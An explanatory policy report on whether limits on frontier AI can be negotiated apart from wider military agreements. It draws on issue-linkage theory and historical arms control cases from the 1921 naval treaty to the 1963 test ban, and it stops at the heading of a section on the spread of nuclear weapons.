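# Whether arms control over advanced AI can be negotiated separately from wider military agreements

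## What would it mean to limit advanced AI separately from other arms?

In arms control, states agree to limits on developing, holding or using weapons or military capabilities. They have tried it with exploding bullets, poison gas, warships, submarines and nuclear missiles, with mixed results. In the 2020s researchers and some officials began to ask whether it could extend to artificial intelligence, especially the most capable models, which a small number of mostly American and Chinese companies build. Anyone who wants such limits has to decide early whether the parties should negotiate over AI alone or tie it to other matters that divide them, such as nuclear forces, conventional weapons, export controls on computer chips or a regional war.

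### The basic terms

Countries can agree to arms control without being friends. In their classic 1961 account, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that military rivals also share interests in avoiding a war neither wants, holding down the cost and risk of an arms race, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) reproduces the passage.

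*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, explains that arms control agreements apply at different points in a weapon's life. Non-proliferation treaties keep states from acquiring the underlying technology. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions forbid the weapons but not the technology behind them. New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed the weapons but capped their number. Other rules cover only how armies may use a weapon in war. Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to matter little, since states have broken binding treaties and kept informal understandings. Lamberth and Scharre attribute the difference mainly to reciprocity, the fear that a rival will answer a violation in kind.

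Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, which can be used for both civilian and military tasks. Because the level of capability this implies keeps changing, lawmakers have looked for a measurable criterion, most often training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, and the AI Diffusion Framework, an American export rule that Washington has since dropped, set one at 10^26, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). California's SB 53 also uses a threshold of 10^26 to define a "frontier model", according to the text reproduced on the legal site Counsel Stack.

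Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. The research group Epoch AI calls it useful but warns that a fixed threshold will catch more and more models unless regulators raise it. Better methods also let developers do more with the same number of operations. Lamberth and Scharre cite image recognition, where the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. If frontier models followed that pace, the compute needed for a given level of performance would halve four times in three years, to one-sixteenth of the original amount.

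*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes verification as whatever gives one party greater confidence that the other is following the rules, usually by detecting violations. Some treaties provide for inspectors. Others, including the first US–Soviet limits on strategic weapons, relied on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence. AI is hard to verify by either method, because a missile that uses it looks much like one that doesn't, and a state can change the software after the inspectors have left. Hardware is easier to monitor, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make.

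### One model, several users

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. Much of it needs some adaptation to move from one use to the other. A frontier model often needs none, because its developer trains it for general skills, such as reading code or planning a long task, and users decide how to apply them.

One example is Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026 and withheld from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the bank JPMorganChase was among the first partners to receive it for defensive security work. That same month, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing two unnamed sources, reported that the National Security Agency was using it too. The agency is an intelligence service under the US Department of Defense, which was then calling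 Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Anthropic also says its own protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with the model's successor, Mythos 5.

A model that can find a hole in a bank's software can also find one in an adversary's, so a bank and a spy agency don't need models from separate training runs. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current restricted version of Mythos as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy; the two differ in their safeguards and in who may use them. An inspector who counted chips and operations during training would learn nothing about which customers the model would later serve.

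Two properties often come up in arguments about controlling dual-use technology. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Frontier AI's distinguishability looks low, and its integration is rising. For example, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced that ChatGPT would join a Pentagon platform with 3 million civilian and military users.

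### What an agreement could limit

"Limiting AI" can mean at least four quite different things, and they reach into military affairs to very different degrees.

An agreement could cap the scale of training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest draft of such an agreement. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. That ceiling is a hundredth of California's threshold and below the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. To make cheating hard, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored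 facilities.

Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better data and algorithms would still bring progress under a cap of this kind. Scher and colleagues add restrictions on research for that reason. A cap also applies to both companies and armies unless the drafters include a military exemption, a clause that leaves military or national security activity outside the rules.

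A second option is to forbid particular uses of AI without restricting training. In the best-known case, the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Two years later, in Shenzhen, Xi went somewhat further with Biden's successor, Donald Trump. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Neither side has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Rules on use require the parties to give up little technology, but a rival can rarely see whether the other side keeps them. Lamberth and Scharre doubt that an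 adversary could observe what AI does inside a nuclear command system.

Negotiators could also limit particular military systems, such as swarms of small drones that hunt people. A rule that allowed "dumb" armed drones and banned "smart" ones would be nearly impossible to check, so Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states could prohibit all small armed drones, whatever software they carry. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile rather than only the nuclear-armed ones. However, a ban on all small armed drones would restrict conventional weapons, including some with no AI.

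The most modest option is for the parties to tell each other when something goes wrong, without limiting anything. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents while their military and trade talks continued. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step to reduce secrecy and prevent accidental escalation, like the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 after the Cuban Missile Crisis. It argues that the channel is not arms control, because it restrains no one's development and has no means of verification or enforcement.

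### Three kinds of linkage

Linkage means making agreement on one issue depend on another. Negotiators can do this in three ways, which people often confuse. The examples here are invented.

Linkage by scope puts several weapons or technologies under one set of limits. For example, the first article of a treaty might cap each party's largest training run, and the second might cap its long-range missiles. Because each state would hold one ratification vote on the whole text, it could not accept the first article without the second.

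Linkage by package uses separate treaties that depend on each other. For example, the United States and China might sign one treaty on training compute and another on chip exports. A clause in each would delay its entry into force until the other was ratified, and end it if the other lapsed.

Linkage by conduct ties an AI treaty to the other party's behaviour, without a second agreement. For example, a legislature might refuse to vote on a finished AI treaty until the other party's navy ends its blockade of a neighbour, even though the treaty has nothing to do with the blockade.

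Conversely, a state can use another issue as leverage to get a deal on AI. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will never accept an agreed slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should be ready to threaten it with trade restrictions until both sides accept limits.

An agreement on AI is separate, as the term is used here, if neither its conclusion nor its survival formally depends on another agreement. This test is fairly narrow, so an agreement can pass it and still be tied to other matters in practice. The ban on small armed drones would pass because no other treaty would have to exist first, even though the ban would reach well into conventional arms. The treaty held up by the blockade would also pass, because a blockade is not an agreement. A treaty that covered only training compute would fail if its last article made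 it conditional on a deal on chip exports.

The Shenzhen understanding is separate in substance as well as form. Bessent insisted that it had nothing to do with the competition over AI, and neither government treated it as void when the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips that same week. But it covers the conduct of military operations in general, so it is still connected to wider military affairs.

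Exit clauses can later link a separate AI agreement to other issues again. Finke observes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let a party withdraw if it disclosed the extraordinary events behind its decision. If the drafters of an AI agreement worded such a clause loosely, a party could cite an unrelated crisis as its reason for leaving.

### The two positions

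Some people think states can address the shared dangers of AI separately from wider military agreements. An accidental nuclear escalation, an engineered pandemic or an AI system that no one controls would hurt both great powers, whichever of them built the model. Bill Bishop, in *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, a text he drafted with the help of an AI model, argues that the two governments can work on such risks without resolving their technological rivalry or trusting each other much. Alarm can also make talks possible. The Los Angeles Times reported that worry in both capitals over Mythos had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel before President Trump's 2026 visit to China. On this view, waiting for a broader settlement is dangerous. Scher and colleagues expect verification to become harder as chips spread, and Lamberth and Scharre note that states sometimes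 find it easier to ban a weapon before their armed forces rely on it. A first narrow agreement might also lead to others, as the early US–Soviet agreements on strategic weapons did.

Others hold that a limit on frontier AI is a limit on military power, and that states will bargain over it as such. War on the Rocks lists what armed forces hope to gain from AI, including better intelligence, faster targeting, command and control, and autonomous vehicles. Nobody yet knows how large those gains will be, which makes governments less willing to sign any of them away. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* similarly argues that both governments treat AI as an instrument of national power and that neither can hold back while the other presses on. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times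 after leaving office that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". If these accounts are right, each side will want something in return for a limit, whether for staying behind or for giving up its lead. Those concessions would have to come from outside AI, in chips, trade, missiles or the forces around Taiwan.

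## When does tying issues together help negotiators, and when does it block them?

If a state wants something in return for accepting a limit on AI, the other side can give way on another issue. Governments rarely pay each other in cash for a change of policy, as Conconi points out in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (2018), a survey of the economic theory. Negotiators also link issues to punish cheating, extract a concession by threat or delay a deal they don't want.

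### Linkage as compensation

The best-known attempts at linkage in the 1970s looked like power plays, in which a country dominant on one issue tried to use that position to get its way on others. Tollison and Willett (1979) argued in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* that linkage could also benefit both sides, much as trade does. In *Some Aspects of the Public-Choice Approach to International Economic Relations*, Willett (1980) summarizes the argument that when governments cannot pay each other directly, they can reach more deals that benefit everyone by linking issues on which different countries gain and lose.

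Suppose two states, A and B, are discussing a cap on AI training. Compared with no agreement, the cap would leave A worse off by 2 arbitrary points and B better off by 5, so A refuses. A limit on another weapon would leave A better off by 4 points and B worse off by 1, so B refuses. If they agree to both limits together, both are better off, A by 2 points and B by 4.

| | Value to A | Value to B |
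|---|---|---|
| AI cap | −2 | +5 |
| Limit on another weapon | +4 | −1 |
| **Both together** | **+2** | **+4** |
| Third issue | +1 | −6 |
| **All three together** | **+3** | **−2** |

Money could replace the second limit. If B paid A the equivalent of 3 points for the AI cap alone, A would end up 1 point ahead and B 2 points ahead. The second limit matters because B can't or won't make that payment.

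In practice, neither state knows how much the other values each issue, and each has a reason to exaggerate how much a concession would hurt it. Talks over several issues can reveal some of this information. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, notes that countries often admit to caring less about one issue than another, and that the other side learns from these admissions what they would be willing to fight for.

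The most direct test of linkage as compensation comes from military alliances. Treaty databases record only successful talks, so Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, used diplomatic histories to add failed ones. The full collection has 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945 that involved at least one European power, of which 127 failed. Poast matched talks that included an offer of trade concessions with similar talks that did not. His dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, reports that such an offer raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points between 1860 and 1945. Historians may have overlooked some offers in failed talks, and when Poast allowed for this, the largest possible effect fell to 23 points.

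The same method gave the opposite result for 1815 to 1859, when a trade offer lowered the chance of agreement by 51 percentage points. Poast had expected trade offers to do little good in those years, because European governments did not yet value freer trade much and many suspected that it mainly served Britain.

Both estimates rest on very few cases, since only 12 of the 308 negotiations included a trade offer. Allies also usually share an enemy, whereas the parties to an arms control treaty may be preparing to fight each other. Even among allies, compensation may matter less than whether their basic aims are compatible. Poast's later book, which the scholarly forum ISSF discussed in a roundtable, finds that alliance talks tend to succeed when the parties agree on whom they would fight and how, and to fail when they disagree, especially if they have attractive alternatives.

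### Linkage as a way to block or stall

*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) examines what happens when negotiators add or remove issues and parties. Adding an issue or party can create, shrink or eliminate a zone of possible agreement, which is the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal.

Adding the third issue in the table makes the deal unacceptable to B. The issue gives A 1 point but takes 6 from B, so the package of three would leave A 3 points better off and B 2 points worse off than with no deal. If A insists on including it, both states lose the two-issue deal that each wanted.

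A may be sincere, since it would gain 3 points from the three-issue package and only 2 from the two-issue deal. But a state that never wanted an AI cap, and doesn't want to be blamed for refusing one, could make the same demand. B may be able to tell the difference only after it refuses. If A is sincere, it should then drop the third issue, because 2 points are better than none, but if it is stalling, it will probably replace that issue with another demand B can't meet.

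Large packages also cause unintended delay. Conconi cites the added cost and time of bargaining as one reason governments don't link issues more often. Governments can lose track of their own negotiators too. Willett describes talks on the law of the sea so complicated that governments found it extremely hard to monitor their delegates. Some delegates appear to have offered unauthorised concessions because they were personally committed to getting a deal.

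States may also argue about the order of talks. Conconi describes a model by Copeland in which countries negotiate over trade and pollution. A country that exports goods whose production pollutes heavily wants to settle free trade first, because free trade would commit it to polluting more and so strengthen its position in the pollution talks. The importing country would rather negotiate both at once. A demand to deal with one issue before another can therefore be an attempt to gain a bargaining advantage, even from a state that wants both agreements.

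Linkage by conduct often works as a threat. *The Politics of Linkage* (Stein 1980) uses simple games, with two players and two choices each, to separate mutual linkage from coerced and threat-induced linkage. Mutual linkage lets both states escape an outcome that each finds worse than some available alternative. A threat's success depends largely on whether the other side believes it, and Stein notes that its credibility depends partly on whether the threatened act can be undone. A kidnapper who kills the hostages can't bring them back, but a legislature that holds up an AI treaty can release it at any time, so it loses fairly little by carrying out its threat.

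The same arithmetic applies to adding parties. Sebenius gives the example of an owner who wants to sell a business of uncertain value to a buyer who dislikes risk even more than the owner does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the business is worth 100 on average. The owner would accept 90, but the buyer would pay only 80. If four such buyers split the business equally, the total they deduct for risk falls from 20 to 5, so together they would pay 95, which the owner would accept. Extra states might spread the risks of an AI agreement in a similar way, though each would bring its own demands. Willett often prefers smaller negotiations among the countries with the most at stake.

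### Linkage as enforcement

Arms control depends heavily on each side's fear that if it violates the agreement, the other will do the same. Tying issues together can strengthen that fear, because the other side can then retaliate on several issues at once.

Suppose a state would gain 2 points by cheating on a missile limit but lose 5 when its rival retaliated. That limit would hold, with 3 points to spare. Cheating on an AI cap would gain the state 4 points and lose it only 3, so the cap would fail on its own. Now suppose the rival will abandon both limits if the state breaks either one. The state then has no reason to cheat on only one, and cheating on both would gain it 6 points but lose it 8, so it complies with both. McGinnis (1986), in *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, proved more generally that linked strategies can make cooperation possible on issues where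 it would not be rational in isolation.

Linkage doesn't always help. When the issues are alike and don't affect each other, it increases the temptation to cheat as much as the punishment. If both limits resembled the AI cap, cheating on both would gain the state 8 points and lose it 6, so linking them would achieve nothing. Conconi traces this result to Bernheim and Whinston, who studied firms that collude in several markets. When linkage does help, it may weaken one agreement to support the other. In the example, the loss from cheating exceeded the gain by 3 points under the missile limit alone, but exceeds it by only 2 under the combined deal.

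Theorists disagree about what happens when the value of one issue depends on another. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* finds that linkage strengthens enforcement when issues are substitutes, meaning that losing both hurts more than the two losses would separately. It finds the reverse for complements, which are worth more together. Yet in Limão's model of trade and pollution, which Conconi also surveys, linkage can strengthen cooperation on both issues when they are complements. Negotiators therefore can't determine from theory alone whether tying an AI cap to nuclear limits would make the cap easier to enforce.

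There is some evidence that treaties hold better when they link issues. Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, studied buffer states, which lie between two countries that are at war or recently were. These states are a hard test because their allies have good reason to abandon them. According to Poast's dissertation, buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded and occupied less often than those in other alliances, and their partners took advantage of them less often. Part of the difference may reflect selection, since governments may add trade clauses to alliances they already mean to honour.

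States can also use linkage to put pressure on outsiders. A country that stays out of an AI agreement still benefits from whatever safety the agreement brings, so members might refuse to trade with that country until it joins. Barrett and Dannenberg (2022), in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements*, studied this idea for shared goods such as a stable climate. They found that when each country decides for itself whether to link, success depends even in the best case on countries coordinating their choices, which they can't count on doing. Currarini and Marchiori (2022), in *Issue linkage*, warn that linking two independent issues can leave countries worse off overall unless members can almost completely exclude outsiders from the benefits of the less critical issue.

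Linked punishment can also spread a dispute from one agreement to another. In *Linkage Politics*, Lohmann (1997) showed that when governments link domestic and international bargains, a breach in one can bring down the other, and that under some conditions they do better keeping the two separate. The danger is greater where violations are hard to confirm, as they are with AI. A mistaken accusation about a training run could then end a missile treaty that was working.

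### How often a package would fail

Suppose a package needs agreement on three issues, and each issue has a 20% chance every year of being blocked, for example by an election or a border clash. If these risks are independent, the package has a 51% chance of surviving the year (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), compared with 80% for an agreement on one issue. Over five years at the same rates, the chances fall to about 4% for the package and 33% for the single agreement.

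Political trouble often affects several issues at once, contrary to the independence assumption. A war scare could stop talks on AI, missiles and trade in the same week. The package's chance of surviving the year would be 0.80, the same as the single agreement's, if the same events always blocked all three issues, and 0.40 if no two issues ever ran into trouble in the same year.

Linking issues may also change the risk to each one. A government that stands to lose three benefits may try harder to protect each, but it would have to cut the yearly risk on each issue from 20% to about 7% to make the package as durable as the single agreement. Opponents may also try harder, because they need to block only one issue to stop all three.

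The comparison also assumes that the AI agreement could exist alone. In the earlier example it couldn't, because A would refuse the cap without the other limit. A package of those two issues would survive the year with probability 0.64, which is low but better than no agreement. When both sides already want an agreement, they have much less reason to risk linking it to another issue. If a channel for reporting AI incidents is worth 1 point to each state, making it depend on missile talks would endanger it without making either state more willing to accept it.

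### Winning approval at home

Tying issues together can help leaders reach agreement with foreign governments and win the approval they need at home. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, describes these as two games that leaders play at once. At the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, West Germany promised extra spending or tax cuts worth 1% of its national product, and the United States promised to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. President Jimmy Carter's energy programme had been stuck in Congress before the summit. Putnam considers Bonn the clearest case of a summit package that left every participant happier.

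Linking issues can also win an agreement new domestic supporters. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, studied US trade negotiations with Japan and Europe from 1970 to 1999. Agriculture was among the hardest sectors to open, but formally linking it to industrial trade encouraged both Japan and Europe to open it, because more than farming then depended on the result. Davis adds that institutions made the link more believable. The link was strict in the Uruguay Round of world trade talks, where members had to accept most of the agreements as a whole.

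Whether tying issues together helps a treaty through a legislature depends on which members oppose each issue. The US Senate approves a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present vote for it, which means 67 if all 100 attend. An AI cap that 40 senators oppose would therefore fail. If 10 of those 40 want a missile limit enough to accept the cap with it, and nobody else changes sides, a treaty combining the two would pass with 70 votes. If instead 20 senators oppose the cap and a different 20 oppose the missile limit, each treaty would pass alone with 80 votes, but a combined one could face 40 opponents and fail.

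## Have states managed to limit one kind of weapon while leaving the rest for later?

States have often limited one kind of weapon and left others for later. Between 1921 and 1972, they separately limited battleships, most forms of nuclear testing, the spread of nuclear weapons, and biological weapons. They failed to do the same for atomic energy, the case most like AI because it too had both civilian and military uses. A separate limit may succeed because the weapon matters less to the parties, because they can verify compliance more easily, or because they promise to deal with other weapons later, but none of these reasons explains every case.

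### Battleships, 1921–22

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building expensive new battleships. The United States invited eight other countries to a conference in Washington. Its Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference on 12 November 1921 by proposing that the three largest navies stop building and scrap dozens of ships. Five of the countries signed a naval treaty on 6 February 1922. It allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each.

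Japan's delegates had asked for 70% of the American tonnage but accepted 60% in return for a concession on bases. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed in Article XIX of the treaty not to build new fortifications or naval bases in many of their Pacific territories, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. Without a strong base nearby, an American fleet would have to fight thousands of miles from its repair yards, so a smaller Japanese fleet could still defend its home waters. This was linkage by scope, since one treaty covered both ships and bases.

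The Americans had their own reasons to link issues. Britain and Japan had been allies since 1902, so American planners had to consider a war against both fleets. The Four-Power Treaty, which the United States, Britain, Japan and France signed on 13 December 1921, replaced that alliance with a promise to respect one another's Pacific islands and to consult in a dispute. In the Nine-Power Treaty of 6 February 1922, the signatories agreed to respect China's independence and territory and to give one another an equal chance to trade there.

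No clause made the three treaties depend on one another, and the naval treaty took effect in August 1923, two years before the Nine-Power Treaty. This mattered after Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. In a public letter of February 1932, Secretary of State Henry Stimson argued that the United States had given up its lead in battleships, and left Guam and the Philippines without new fortifications, partly because of the promises about China. But the naval limits stayed in force until the end of 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it would leave.

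Most admirals considered battleships the core of a navy, but limits on them were easy to check. A battleship took years to build and was almost impossible to hide, so the parties did without inspectors and notified each other of details such as a new ship's displacement and the date they laid its keel.

The conference left out many of the harder issues. France refused to discuss its army, and the delegates could not agree on how many submarines each navy should have. They limited the size and guns of each cruiser but not the number, so the navies competed by building cruisers instead, until Britain, the United States and Japan capped those too at London in 1930. A cap on the largest AI training runs could similarly shift effort towards methods that need less compute.

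### Atomic energy, 1946–52

The materials and plants that produce atomic power can also help produce bombs. An American planning paper that the State Department later published warned that any country using atomic energy for industry would be close to being able to build a bomb, and that no realistic inspection system was yet in sight.

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls. Its members were the Security Council countries and Canada. The commission was supposed to work towards eliminating not only atomic weapons but also "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction".

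*The Baruch Plan*, which the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented on 14 June 1946, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, starting with uranium mining. The authority would license governments and their citizens to do safer work, such as running research reactors. Only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, so if inspectors found one in anyone else's hands, it would be a clear violation. Baruch admitted that the line between dangerous and safe activities was not "hard and fast", and he wanted the authority to review it as the science changed.

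The main idea of Baruch's plan came from an earlier American report by a panel that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Baruch's most important addition, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, was punishment that no country could veto in the Security Council. In *A forerunner of the NPT?*, the chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt, who advised the French delegation, explains that the United States would hand over its know-how first, then its plants and fissile material, and only at the end its military laboratories and finished bombs. Long before that last step, foreign staff would enter the Soviet Union to survey its uranium.

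The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order five days later. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, which only the United States had at the time, within three months of ratifying the treaty. Each government would enforce the ban through its own laws, without international inspectors.

Both governments saw the bomb as part of a wider military balance. Goldschmidt writes that the United States was demobilising its army and relied on the bomb to offset Soviet divisions in Europe, while the Soviet Union relied on the secrecy of its military and industrial sites for protection against an atomic attack. Baruch told the commission that a country would not give up a winning weapon without some guarantee against other weapons, and perhaps against war itself. In a letter to Baruch (*The Chief of Staff to the Commander in Chief*), Admiral William Leahy,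 President Harry Truman's chief of staff, advised against any limit on American bomb production until the Allies had ratified peace treaties with their former enemies and inspection had proved effective in tests.

But Baruch's military advisers wanted to keep other weapons out of the talks. The State Department's *Notes of a Meeting Between the United States Delegation* (1946) records their discussion on 22 August. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, expected that adding other weapons would hopelessly complicate the commission's work, and preferred to start talks on them later. Admiral Turner thought "weapons of mass destruction" was too vague to define. Baruch's colleague John Hancock pointed out that nobody knew how to control biological weapons, so the United States could propose only a convention without controls, which would help Gromyko because he was offering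 much the same thing for atomic weapons.

Even a limit on atomic energy alone would have affected other military forces. Turner thought it absurd to encourage atomic engines in freighters while forbidding them in warships. Hancock saw a real danger in allowing them in battleships, because their reactors could make material for bombs.

On 29 October 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, linked atomic weapons to all other weapons in a proposal to the UN General Assembly. He called for a general reduction of armaments, with a ban on the military use of atomic energy as its primary aim. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Soviet archives, Molotov told Joseph Stalin that the Americans were attacking the proposal because it lacked international control, and he asked to add a point on inspection.

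Stalin agreed on 9 November and was willing to debate atomic energy and other arms together, but he wanted them monitored separately. An atomic ban would need constant monitoring, he wrote in *Incoming Cable No. 2030* (1946), but once countries had reduced their other forces, further checks would be unnecessary and "not to our advantage".

The link may also have been a way to gain time. The Wilson Center notes that Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly. He therefore had reason to offer a coherent alternative to Baruch's plan whether or not he wanted an agreement. Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb.

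After the General Assembly approved a general resolution on arms reduction on 14 December 1946, the Security Council had to decide who would work on it. The United States wanted a new commission that would be barred from considering atomic matters, and the Soviet Union objected. The UN Security Council's *Hundred and Fourth Meeting* (1947) records the debate on 12 February. Brazil's delegate, Aranha, warned that combining the subjects would undo the Atomic Energy Commission's work. Australia's delegate, Hasluck, found the dispute almost unreal because nearly the same governments would sit on both commissions and could move a question from one to the other by walking into the next room. The UN Security Council's *18 (1947). Resolution of 13 February 1947*, passed the next day by 10 votes to none with the Soviet Union abstaining, created a Commission for Conventional Armaments and excluded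 atomic matters from its work.

Separate commissions did little to bring the two sides together. The Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the principles of Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946 by 10 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not pass the Security Council over a Soviet veto.

In June 1947 the Soviet Union moved some way towards accepting inspection. It proposed an international commission whose own inspectors would periodically visit mines and atomic plants and investigate suspected violations. But it still insisted that the ban on atomic weapons take effect before the inspection treaty was concluded. Goldschmidt told colleagues in France that the chance of a general agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. The majority rejected the proposal by 9 votes to 2 on 5 April 1948, and the following month the UN Atomic Energy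 Commission reported that it was at an impasse. Goldschmidt later wondered whether the majority had missed a unique opportunity, though he doubted that either power would have given up the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

The United States then changed its position and sought to negotiate atomic and conventional weapons together. In a speech on 7 November 1951, Truman insisted that a workable system for reducing armaments must include all types of weapons (Truman Library, 1951). He had suggested merging the two commissions a year earlier. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Committee of Twelve* (1951) records an 11–1 vote for a single commission, after the Soviet Union failed to amend the proposal to include a ban on the bomb. A separate atomic agreement was probably less attractive to Washington than it had been in 1946 because the United States had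 lost its atomic monopoly and conventional armies were fighting in Korea.

The United Nations' *Political and Security Questions* describes what each side wanted from the merged talks. The United States, Britain and France proposed that every country disclose its forces and weapons in stages, from the least secret to atomic weapons, while inspectors checked the declarations. They also made any programme conditional on an end to the fighting in Korea. The Soviet Union demanded an unconditional atomic ban and a one-third cut in the forces of the five great powers within a year.

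By December 1951 all four governments agreed that one commission should cover both atomic and conventional weapons, but they still disagreed about whether to disclose information in stages and whether inspection should be continuous. The General Assembly created the new Disarmament Commission on 11 January 1952, and UN Security Council Resolution 97 of 30 January 1952 dissolved the old commission on conventional weapons.

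The separate atomic talks had been blocked by a disagreement over what should happen first, and combining the subjects did not settle it. The United States would not surrender its bombs until inspection was working, and the Soviet Union would not open its territory until the United States had disarmed. Neither trusted the other to complete the later stages. The bomb was also the most important weapon, and inspectors would have needed access to an entire industry to check it.

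In one respect, the negotiators of 1946 had an easier task than AI negotiators. Goldschmidt recalls that nobody then knew how large civilian atomic power would become or which countries would develop it, so international ownership would have displaced few existing businesses. But frontier AI is already in wide civilian and military use.

### Nuclear tests, 1957–63

In 1957, a subcommittee of the Disarmament Commission was still trying to negotiate over everything at once. On 29 August the United States, Britain, France and Canada offered the Soviet Union a package that combined a temporary halt to nuclear tests with an end to the production of fissile material for weapons, cuts in armed forces and inspections to guard against surprise attack. The four governments called its provisions "inseparable".

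The West depended on nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet armies, so it did not want to stop improving them while everything else stayed the same. The Soviet Union wanted to halt testing without the other measures. Ending the production of fissile material then would have left it with a much smaller stockpile than the United States had, and it rejected the package.

Public alarm about radioactive fallout kept up the pressure for a test ban. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began separate talks in Geneva on 31 October 1958. At first the Americans and British wanted a test ban to continue only if other disarmament progressed, but they dropped that condition in January 1959.

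At a summit in Vienna in June 1961, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also tried linkage, proposing to deal with the test ban as part of general and complete disarmament. This time the West refused. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September, so Khrushchev may have wanted a way to put off a treaty without openly opposing one. By the end of November his government was again proposing a separate ban.

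In public at least, the talks eventually narrowed to a dispute over how many inspections to allow each year. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the parties needed to visit suspicious sites. In early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven, as Daley recounts in *Proving the Negative* (2026). Daley describes both numbers as political judgements, rather than technical calculations, about how much doubt each government could accept, made harder because an inspection could also be used for spying.

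Opponents of a full ban also warned that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but estimates of how difficult it would be relied on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so a compromise of five inspections might not have produced a treaty.

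The treaty that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Each party could watch for the banned explosions with its own instruments, without sending inspectors to the others' territory. Khrushchev had also sought a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact that summer, but he settled for the test ban without it.

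The separate treaty was possible both because compliance was easier to check and because it restricted weapons programs only modestly. Weapons laboratories could keep testing underground, and the United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it. France, which was developing its own arsenal, objected to a test ban that left existing nuclear stockpiles in place, and it never signed.

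The preamble to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty committed the parties to seek an end to all nuclear tests. A comprehensive ban did not open for signature until September 1996, 33 years later, and it has never entered into force. Meanwhile, the partial ban had removed much of the fallout that made testing unpopular, which reduced some of the pressure to ban the remaining tests.

### The spread of nuclear weapons, 1968

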